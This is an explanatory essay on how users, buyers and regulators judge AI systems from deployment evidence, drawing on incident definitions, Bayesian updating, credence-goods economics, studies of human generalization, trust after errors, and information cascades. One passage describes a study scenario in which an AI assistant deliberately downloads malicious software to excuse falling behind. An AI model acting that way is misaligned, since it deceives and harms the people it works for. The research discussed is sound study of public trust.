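# How outside observers judge the safety and capabilities of AI systems from deployment experience

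## What an outside observer can see of an AI system

An outside observer of an AI system is anyone who has to judge it without access to its internals or the full logs of its use. Most people who deal with AI are in this position, such as a hospital manager choosing a transcription tool, an official deciding whether to restrict a chatbot, or a patient wondering whether to trust a chatbot's answer about a drug. They rely mostly on deployment experience, which is everything that happens when people use a system for real tasks, as opposed to the tests its developer ran before release. The judgment is hardest for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which people use for many unrelated tasks, most of which the developer did not specify in advance.

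### Observers and their signals

Observers differ in what they have to decide. A prospective user decides whether to use the system, for which tasks, and how much of its output to check. A company buying for its staff makes those choices for thousands of people. A regulator can leave a system alone, demand changes or restrict it. A journalist has to establish whether a user's account is true and whether it is typical, which is often harder. An insurer has to put a price on failures, and an investor wants to know whether failures will make the developer lose customers or court cases. A rough impression of a few tasks can be enough for a user, but an insurer needs something close to a failure rate.

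An outside observer can usually try the system. Other users describe their experiences in conversation, in reviews and on social media, and ratings combine many such opinions into a score. Observers can also see roughly who uses the system, what they use it for, and who has stopped. Journalists, researchers and volunteers write up incidents, some of them for public databases. Lawsuits can bring out documents that nobody would have volunteered. Developers publish test results and safety documents, and they sometimes withdraw a feature or delay a release. When such an action costs the developer money, it can be better evidence than a document that costs it nothing.

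Outside observers lack much of the most useful information about an AI system. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds which information once a system is in use. Hosts, the cloud companies and developers that make a model available, know which applications run on it. Application providers see how people use their own product. Users know their own sessions. Affected people, such as a job applicant whom a screening system turned down, may know only the outcome, and often do not know that an AI system was involved. According to Stein and Dunlop, even the companies have incomplete information, because nobody has settled what to measure. Still, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that private companies hold most of what is known about performance after release, and that policymakers and the public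 cannot access it.

### Incidents, hazards and exposure

Observers need common terms to compare the failures they see. The most widely shared attempt to define them comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

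The definition covers misuse and uses the developer never intended, psychological as well as physical injury, and damage to a person's reputation. It can also apply before release, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. A *serious* incident involves a death or comparably severe harm, though each jurisdiction may set that threshold differently. Small incidents can add up to a serious one.

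An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. If the patient takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a nurse spots the error in time, it is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda count as a hazard. A chatbot that tends to get doses wrong is a hazard even before anyone asks it about a dose.

Neither term covers how much people used the system. Observers also need to know its exposure, which is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in miles for a self-driving car, conversations for a chatbot, or hours of work for an AI agent. Ten incidents may be a very good safety record over a billion conversations, but not over a thousand. Exposure is the figure outsiders are least likely to have. In mid-2024, when Stein and Dunlop wrote, outsiders had to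 infer usage from surveys and data on online activity, because hosts were reluctant to share more for competitive and privacy reasons.

### What tests before release leave open

AI systems need to be observed after release partly because testing can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. After release, at ten million conversations a day, it will happen about a hundred times daily. Drug regulators face the same problem. Clinical trials enrol relatively few people, most of them without other illnesses, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them.

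More testing would help with rare failures, but less with failures that depend on the setting. Stein and Dunlop note that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or another tool, that nobody can foresee every use, and that testing a model with exam questions reveals little about its effects on society. Two AI systems may also interact in ways that neither developer had a chance to test.

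An outside observer can also look at the people around the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines whether the categories that AI researchers use for accidents would have captured several well-known failures. In one of them, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Press reports concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. American accident investigators also found that the human operator had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's managers rarely reviewed how operators behaved, although they had the means to do so. The investigators gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, which no test of the software could have measured.

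The same paper describes a second case, at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool that IBM built on its Watson system. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help in the clinic. No physician was ever confident enough to use it on actual patients, and the program closed. Raji and Dobbe chose which cases to include, so the paper doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that they happen and that a developer can miss them even when looking in the obvious place. Each system in these cases had only one job. Testers of a general-purpose system would need to imagine far more settings.

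### How far one report should move a belief

If use is where the answers are, an observer needs some way to weigh what comes out of it. Say the observer reads that a chatbot told a user to take a harmful dose of a painkiller. Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the weight of that report depend on one number, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. The rule is simplest in odds:

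odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the observer starts with a 10 percent belief that the chatbot is dangerous, meaning that it gives harmful medical advice much more often than an acceptable system would. The odds are then 1 to 9. The observer estimates a 60 percent chance that a dangerous chatbot would lead to a public report like this one in its first month. For a safe chatbot the estimate is 20 percent, because millions of people ask it questions and a few answers will be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 9, which is a belief of 25 percent. The chatbot is still probably safe, although one report has more than doubled the observer's suspicion.

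How alarming the story is does not affect the calculation. If the story would surface about any popular chatbot, safe or dangerous, the ratio is 1 and the observer's belief should not change. A second, independent report with a ratio of 3 would raise the belief from 25 to 50 percent, but a retelling of the first report should leave it at 25. A month with no report has a ratio of 40/80 and would lower the initial 10 percent to about 5, but only if people usually report harms of this kind.

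*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) compares participants' choices in a small artificial market for AI systems with those of a perfectly Bayesian buyer. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without information about the individual systems, participants delegated too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common, and they improved only slightly from round to round.

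The design explains part of that, because it imitates a market so large that a buyer learns little about the next system from one bad purchase. But missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who saw the full quality scores avoided the low-quality systems and still delegated only about 58 percent of predictions to systems that were right nine times in ten. They earned around 20 percent less than if they had delegated every prediction. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason.

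### Search, experience and credence goods

To update on an outcome, an observer must be able to tell whether it was good or bad. Economists classify the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which the buyer discovers only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is the classic case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic replaced more than it needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) adds medical treatment and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city.

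The term has two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, take care to separate. In the sense they adopt, buyers notice how well a purchase served them but do not know what they needed in the first place. In the other, buyers know what they want and cannot find out whether they got it, as with tuna that fishermen are supposed to have caught without harming dolphins. (So one can of tuna has both an experience quality and a credence quality.)

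Both senses apply to AI. A customer who pays for access to a language model may be unable to verify the quantity supplied, like the car owner with the mechanic's bill, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) finds that providers have a significant incentive to exploit this. The second sense matters more for judging safety and reliability, and is the one used from here on.

A chatbot can be all three kinds of good, depending on the task. Its price, its speed and whether it can write in Welsh are search qualities, which a user can check in a few minutes with a free version. Someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email can tell on reading it whether the chatbot did the job, so for that task it is an experience good. For a summary of a contract the user has not read, or advice on whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, it is a credence good, because a fluent wrong answer looks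 just like a right one and the user may never learn which it was. The category also depends on the user, since a dermatologist could judge the advice about the mole. It can also change over time. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the example of a programming solution that fails only in edge cases, so an experience that seemed good was incomplete.

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security vendor's survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, found that 42.4 percent of users reported feeling uncertain because they could not tell whether a response was accurate. Yet 35.5 percent rarely or never checked responses that sounded confident.

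*Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an experiment on whether people can assess an algorithm that advises them. The 1,263 online participants did an estimation task with algorithmic advice whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognize its bias but made their decisions worse. Revealing the correct answer after every round made their decisions better. Such feedback in effect turns a credence good into an experience good, but a user with a medical or legal question usually lacks it.

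The distinction also affects how useful a reputation is. In a market experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on efficiency, while making sellers liable for insufficient quality raised it greatly. In the earlier experiments they review on experience goods, reputation did improve the outcome. Dulleck's buyers could draw only on their own past dealings, so pooled reviews might do better, but only if at least some reviewers can recognize a failure.

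Popularity has a similar weakness as a sign of quality. In a theoretical model by Zhang and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, a more reliable AI system is also slower, and only some users understand the certificates of its reliability. The average advantage that users perceive in it, before price, is λ*v* − ℓ, where *v* is the value of the added reliability, ℓ is the loss from the delay and λ is the share of users who understand the certificates. With *v* = 10, ℓ = 3 and λ = 0.2, the perceived advantage is −1, although the true advantage is 7. The market can then settle on the faster, less reliable product, and an observer who judged reliability by market share would wrongly conclude that this product was the more reliable one.

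Even when users can judge an AI system's usefulness by using it, its safety is largely a credence quality, meaning one they can't verify from use. A programmer can see at once whether a chatbot's code runs, but a security hole in that code may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. The programmer's sessions also don't show whether the chatbot would help a stranger plan the attack.

### From an experience to a decision

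The painkiller example shows how one user's experience can lead to a public decision. A nurse asks the chatbot about a dose and recognizes that the answer is dangerous. She concludes that the chatbot is unreliable on medicine, and perhaps on law, where she has never tried it. This generalization may or may not be sound. She tells her colleagues, some of whom stop using the chatbot, and others copy them without knowing why. If a patient somewhere is harmed, a journalist or database editor may add the case to the public record. An analyst who also knows how much the chatbot is used can turn the recorded cases into a rate. A hospital, insurer or regulator then decides whether to adopt the chatbot, restrict it or wait, more often without such a rate than with one.

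Evidence can be lost at any of these steps. If the user had been a patient with no medical training, it would have been lost at the first step.

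## How people generalize from a few experiences with an AI system

The nurse in the painkiller example began to doubt the chatbot's answers about law after it gave one bad answer about medicine. Everyone who uses a general-purpose system has to make guesses like hers, because nobody can try it on every task. People use these guesses to choose which tasks to give the system, and that choice determines which failures can happen. Users also repeat their guesses to other people, so an outside observer who hears that a chatbot is bad at law may be hearing a guess that someone made after one wrong answer about a dose.

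### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) formally defines how people generalize from one of a model's answers. After a person sees model f answer a question x', the human generalization function b(x | x', f) is the probability they give to the model answering another question x correctly. Their belief before seeing any answer is b(x | f), and the difference between the two shows how far that one answer moved it. For example, someone might think a model has a 60 percent chance of getting a question about metabolism right, then lower that to 40 percent after watching it fail a chemistry question, a change of −20 points.

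To measure the function, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. For each of 15 pairs of questions, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey did not name any model, so the answers reflect beliefs about language models in general rather than about one product.

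In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one question usually did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. Seeing a model get a question about a sitcom right, for example, gives people little reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most later pairs from those. As a result, belief changes are much more common in the final 18,972 examples than they would be in a random sample. People generalize regularly enough that BERT could also predict belief changes it had not seen in training. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a baseline that used only whether the previous answer was right scored 0.60.

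Wrong answers change people's beliefs more than right answers do. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46 percent chance that a person would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. This difference can be rational. Suppose a good system answers 95 percent of questions correctly, a poor one answers 70 percent correctly, and a user thinks the system they are using is equally likely to be either. One right answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/70 in favor of the good system, so it raises the user's belief that the system is good from 50 to 58 percent. One wrong answer has a ratio of 5/30, so it lowers that belief from 50 to 14 percent.

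### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why these guesses matter. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, and the arithmetic model can do nothing else. The calculus model also gets multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The calculus model is at least as good as the arithmetic model on every question. But a user who has watched it solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

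Say there are 100 questions of each kind. The user of the arithmetic model asks only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user of the calculus model asks all 300 questions and gets 200 right, so the better model has the higher error rate in use. Its user gets 100 more right answers than the other user but also 100 wrong ones, so he is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The researchers prove that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of use in which the weaker model does better. The proof doesn't show how common such patterns are.

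Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight language models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. Their score is higher when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong, and doubt counts for more when the stakes are higher. For a user who relies on a model when at least 50 percent confident in its answer, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca the worst, 0.466. For a user who requires 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

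The reversal is small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. At the 99 percent setting, the score measures almost only how much people would doubt a model on questions it gets wrong, so the results imply that people would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. This overconfidence in all eight models is more striking than their ranking.

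All of these models are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with current ones. Newer systems make fewer errors and may make them on different tasks. People's expectations may also have changed, as Vafa and colleagues said they might.

One explanation for the misplaced confidence is that people judge an AI system as they would a person. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, because people learn that first. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people projected human notions of difficulty onto a language model, although those notions did not apply to it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

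### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Vafa and colleagues showed survey participants one answer at a time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked participants' beliefs over a longer session in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task, and participants chose each time whether to accept its output or act on their own.

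Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, a user might believe that an assistant is 70 percent accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it get seven of ten answers right. After five wrong answers in a row, the Bayesian estimate is 7 out of 15, or 47 percent, but a user who updates half as far would still be at 58 percent.

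Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. If an assistant's grammar is any evidence of how well it plans travel, a sensible user should carry over some of their belief from one task to the other. How much depends on how closely the two abilities are related, which users have little chance to find out. The half-speed updating is harder to defend, because a user who starts with a false impression of the system then needs more evidence to lose it than should be necessary.

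### Jagged capability and the decision to adopt

Even a perfect Bayesian would struggle to generalize about a system that is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this unevenness "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of it in which the user's problem is a lack of information about where the system works.

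In Gans's model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the right answer at random points on the line. The average number of these points per unit of length is λ, which is higher for a bigger or better-trained system. Between two neighboring points, the system interpolates. Its expected squared error, σ², is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. Gans assumes that correct answers vary along the line like a random walk, so σ² = d(X − d)/X for a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X.

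The other quantity, q, is the user's tolerance for error. It equals the value a right answer adds over what the user would do without the system, divided by the loss from each unit of squared error. It is higher for someone collecting ideas for a party than for someone looking up a drug dose. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q and not using it is worth 0, so the system is worth using when σ² is below q.

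A user who cannot see σ² for a given task has to rely on the system for every task or for none. Gans calls the first option blind adoption. It is worthwhile if σ², averaged over the tasks the user will actually have, is no greater than q.

That average is worse than it looks, because of what statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans explains it with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long one, so the span under the walker's feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. In the same way, a task is likelier to fall into a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the line. The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap around an average task has length 2/λ. Within a gap of length X, the error averages X/6. The average error a user meets is therefore (2/λ)/6 =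 1/(3λ), and a blind user adopts if and only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

If a system has λ = 2 and a user has q = 0.1, a user who judges by the average gap of 0.5 would expect an error of 0.5/6, or about 0.083. That is below 0.1, so the user would adopt the system. But the average task falls in a gap of length 1, where the error averages about 0.167. Adoption is then worth 1 − 0.167/0.1, or about −0.67 per task, and the user should decline. If the developer doubles λ to 4, the average error falls to 0.083 and adoption is worth about +0.17 per task. The average task still falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap, which may be part of why surprising failures continue while test scores improve.

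The same user could do much better with information about individual tasks. With λ still at 2, if the user could see each task's σ² in advance, they would use the system on about 41 percent of tasks and gain an average of about 0.21 per task, counting tasks done without it as zero. So when a high-stakes profession avoids an AI system, that does not show the system is useless there. It might be good at two tasks in five, and the professionals might have no way of telling which. Wide adoption for low-stakes work also does not show that a system is reliable enough for someone with a smaller q.

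Gans's theoretical model makes convenient assumptions. It has only one dimension, and it spreads the system's knowledge evenly at random, whereas real systems can be weak across whole subjects. It also assumes that the blind user knows the average error exactly, which real users don't. Trying the system has one advantage over reading a benchmark, because a random sample of a user's own tasks includes the long gaps in the right proportion. But few people sample their tasks at random, and Gans finds that learning where a system works is slow when its reliability is very uneven or tasks differ in many ways. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that repeated use cannot fully correct people who overrate or underrate an AI system.

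### Spillover from one system to others

People also judge AI systems they have never used by the failures of other systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

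| Study by Longoni and colleagues | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b, social security | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c, unemployment fraud | 202 with a technical background | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2, unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| 3, no information about similarity | 403 online workers across both versions | 5.28 | 4.39 |
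| 3, participants read that the systems or people differ | as above | 4.64 | 4.45 |

In every row but the last, participants expected the other algorithm to fail more than the other person. In the studies where the paper gives a standardized effect size, the gap was between 0.34 and 0.65 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. After reading about an algorithm's failure, participants also said they were less inclined to apply for benefits or services that used another algorithm than participants in the human version were to apply where a person decided. This gap was between 0.27 and 0.55 standard deviations.

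Study 3 is the best evidence that the gap does not reflect a lower opinion of algorithms to begin with, which is a possible explanation because everyone in these studies read about a failure. The gap nearly disappeared among participants who read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it should have remained. Longoni and colleagues explain the effect by social categorization, in which people see AI systems as an out-group and tend to think the members of an out-group are all alike. In Study 2, ratings of how similar the algorithms or people were to one another accounted statistically for most of the gap, while knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

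Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied judgments of morality rather than competence. Participants read about an assistant at work that either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or downloaded ordinary software in the usual way. They then rated both the assistant and the group it belonged to on how likely each was to act immorally, how likely each was to act morally, and how much moral concern each deserved.

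The first study (N = 720) found no significant difference between AIs and humans in how far the judgment spread to the group. Immorality ratings on a seven-point scale were higher after the misdeed than after the neutral story, both for chatbot assistants in general (3.93 against 2.74) and for human assistants in general (3.49 against 2.67). Tests comparing the effects for AIs and humans gave p = 0.07 for immorality, 0.58 for morality and 0.94 for moral concern.

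The second study (N = 684) did find a difference. This time the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The misdeed raised the immorality rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but the rating of humans only from 4.05 to 4.15. Even after the misdeed, participants thought AIs less likely to act immorally than humans, so the double standard in the paper's title refers to how much one event changed the ratings. People have known humans all their lives, so one more bad human adds little to what they know, but one bad AI may be a large part of what they have heard about AIs. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AI.

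Both papers used short written stories. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which people worked with several algorithms themselves. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### When one failure is evidence about other systems

The experimenters mostly treat spillover as a mistake. This is reasonable for the state agencies. Longoni and colleagues note that agencies buy their systems from various contractors or develop them in-house, so two states' algorithms are unlikely to be much alike. But participants who hadn't read this could not have known it. Two states might well have bought the same software, whereas a clerk in Arkansas and a clerk in Kentucky are certainly different people. A Bayesian with no further information would therefore generalize somewhat more from one algorithm to another than from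 one clerk to another.

For products built on general-purpose models the case is stronger. A medical chatbot and a legal chatbot from different companies may run on the same underlying model, with different instructions and a different logo. Suppose an observer learns that product A has a certain flaw, such as giving in when a user insists on a wrong answer. The probability that product B has it too is

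s × k + (1 − s) × p

where s is the probability that A and B share a model, k is the probability that B has the flaw if they do, and p is the probability that B has it if they don't. With p = 0.1, k = 0.8 and an even chance of a shared model, the failure of A raises the probability for B from 10 to 45 percent. With only a 5 percent chance of a shared model, it rises to about 14 percent. Two companies that train separate models by the same method could also produce the same flaw, and then p is itself higher after A's failure than before.

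A nurse who gets a wrong dose from one chatbot may be right to distrust a second one that she has never opened, depending on what caused the error. If the cause was an outdated drug table that one company had added to its product, the error is very unlikely to carry over to other products, even those that share a model. If the cause was the model's tendency to state guesses confidently, other products that use the model are likely to have the same problem. An outside observer often knows neither the cause of the failure nor which model a product runs on. The same reasoning applies to good experiences, since a shared strength is as likely to carry over as a shared weakness.

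On both the psychological and the rational accounts, people generalize because they think AI systems are alike. The accounts differ on whether that belief follows the facts. Study 3 suggests that it can, since participants who read that the algorithms differed stopped treating them as a group. The study did not test whether spillover also grows when it should, because no participants were told that two systems ran on the same model. Technical experts generalized about as much as everyone else, but this does not settle the matter, because people who know the industry also know how often software gets reused. In Manoli's second study, participants do seem to have made a plain error. The misconduct of a single assistant, Ezal, lowered their opinion of all AIs, a category so broad that most of its members can have little in common with Ezal.

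### How trust responds to errors

People can form quite different opinions of an AI system after seeing it make the same number of errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 participants a classifier that labeled 14 images as harmful or harmless. For most participants, it made one mistake, always a false alarm, which came first, last or somewhere in between. Some participants imagined themselves as military operators and others as social media moderators.

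Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the system's one mistake was severe and came last. A mild mistake in the same position left it at 3.35. The effect of a late, severe mistake was statistically significant only in the military setting, where trust was 0.85 points lower than among participants who saw no mistakes. Severity ought to matter, because trust should depend on how much harm an error would do. The effect of timing is harder to justify unless the user has reason to think the system is getting worse, because 13 correct labels out of 14 are otherwise the same evidence in any order. The opinions an observer collects from users may therefore depend heavily on what happened just before the users gave them.

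Sometimes a failure does not measurably reduce trust in the AI system involved. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a technician with AI support either succeeded or failed. Among the 219 participants who judged such a technician, failure lowered trust in the technician but did not significantly change trust in the AI. A sample of that size could miss a small effect. Still, the result suggests that when the public deals with a professional rather than directly with the AI system, the professional may take most of the blame. Public opinion of the AI will then be a poor guide to how often it contributes to failures.

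Older research found that people forgive algorithms less than they forgive humans, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser until they saw both make mistakes, and then they abandoned the algorithm more readily. The Conversation's *As the status quo shifts we’re becoming more forgiving* describes a newer experiment that suggests the aversion may depend on what people are used to. The researchers told participants that either humans or algorithms had traditionally done a task, and then showed them an error. Participants judged the algorithm's error more harshly when humans were the norm, but became more forgiving of the algorithm and harsher on the human when algorithms were the norm.

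The article predicts that people will grow more tolerant of AI as it becomes ordinary. That is plausible, but in the experiment the researchers varied only how they described a task, and they did not track opinions over time. If the prediction is right, complaints about AI systems could become less common even if the systems don't improve.

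## Learning from other users' choices, ratings and complaints

People who have never tried an AI system can still learn from those who have. Suppose another hospital is thinking of buying the chatbot from the painkiller example. Its managers can count the hospitals that already use it, read reviews, look up its place in a public ranking and search for complaints. This evidence rests on individual impressions, including the errors people make when they generalize from a few answers. Across many users, those errors can cancel out or be repeated, depending on what users can see of each other's choices and opinions.

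### Copying other people's choices

A choice is easy to see, but it doesn't show the reasons behind it. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which people choose in turn and see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. These people can reasonably ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, even when those choices are wrong. Economists call this an information cascade, and once it starts, later choices add no information. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) gives the familiar example of a visitor to an unknown place who picks the busy restaurant over the emptier one.

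Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to be good or bad for hospitals. Each hospital runs a short private trial, which is right 70 percent of the time. The hospitals then decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the other hospitals' trial results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, a hospital follows its own trial.

The first hospital does what its trial suggests. So does the second, because a trial that contradicts the first hospital's decision leaves the evidence balanced. If both adopt, the third hospital can infer two favorable trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 7/3. If its own trial went badly, its odds that the chatbot is good are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a belief of 70 percent, so it adopts against its own evidence. It would also have adopted after a favorable trial, so the fourth hospital learns nothing from its decision. The fourth hospital therefore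 faces the same choice and adopts, as does every later hospital.

If the chatbot is bad, the first two trials are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and all later hospitals adopt it. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and all later hospitals reject it. Otherwise the two trials cancel out, and the third hospital is in the same position as the first. The hospitals therefore settle on the wrong choice with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), about 15.5 percent. If 101 hospitals had pooled their trials and followed the majority, they would have been wrong in fewer than one in ten thousand cases.

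An outside observer may therefore learn almost nothing from the number of adopters. A thousand adopters in a cascade provide a likelihood ratio of 0.49/0.09, or 5.4, the same as the first two. One more accurate trial can also break the cascade. If a later hospital runs a trial that is right 90 percent of the time and gets a bad result, its odds that the system is good fall to 5.4 × 1/9 = 0.6, and it declines. If the other hospitals know how accurate that trial was, they again have reason to follow their own results.

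According to the research survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), whether a cascade forms depends on what people can observe. The hospitals in the example could have avoided their cascade by publishing their trial results. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) even found that participants benefited from being able to imitate one another in an experiment where all information was public.

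### When imitation makes a crowd more informative

In the 1992 models, imitation wastes information. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows that imitation can instead be informative when people see only the most recent choices and don't know how long the crowd has been growing. In the model, only some people know whether the new product is good, and adopting it costs some people more than others. Those with low costs always adopt, while those with high costs want to adopt only if the product is good.

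Suppose half of people have high costs, one in five knows whether the product is good, and each person sees the last five choices. First assume that uninformed people with high costs never adopt. Then 60 percent of people adopt a good product and 50 percent adopt a bad one, so five adoptions in a row favor the product being good by a likelihood ratio of (0.6/0.5)⁵, or about 2.5.

Now suppose that these uninformed people adopt whenever the last five people did. Nobody breaks a run of adoptions if the product is good, but if it is bad, the one person in ten who has high costs and knows the truth will break it. Antić and Pei's formula then gives a likelihood ratio of 7.2 for the same five adoptions. The observer cannot tell whether the run is five people long or five hundred, but widespread imitation makes a long run more likely, and in a long run many informed people have had the chance to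 refuse and none has. Where the model allows both more and less imitation, everyone is at least as well off with more.

The result depends on enough informed people acting on what they know, whatever the crowd does. If only one person in a hundred knows the truth, the ratio with full imitation falls from 7.2 to 1.3. Wide adoption of a chatbot may therefore be decent evidence that it writes useful code, which many programmers can judge, but poor evidence that it is safe, which few users can judge. Antić and Pei also find that if people hear about the product only from recent adopters, imitation can make a crowd less informative when most people have low costs and few are informed.

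### Reviews and the selection effect

A review gives more information than a purchase because it describes what happened afterwards. In the model of online reviews in *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), herding does not arise, since buyers rate their own experience and not the crowd's opinion. But a selection effect makes reviews harder to interpret, because only people who already expected to like a product buy it and can review it.

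In the model, a buyer's satisfaction is

*u* = θ + ζ + *Q* − *p*

where θ is the buyer's taste for what they can see beforehand, ζ is the part of their taste that they discover only through use, *Q* is 1 for a high-quality product and 0 for a low-quality one, and *p* is the price. Someone who thinks the quality is high with probability *q* buys if θ + *q* − *p* is at least zero, taking the average of ζ as zero.

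Suppose the price is 1, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and the product is good. If it has a bad reputation, with *q* = 0.1, only people with θ above 0.9 buy it, and their average satisfaction is 0.95 + 1 − 1 = 0.95. If it has a good reputation, with *q* = 0.9, everyone with θ above 0.1 buys it, and average satisfaction is 0.55. The same product gets better reviews when its reputation is worse, because only enthusiasts buy it.

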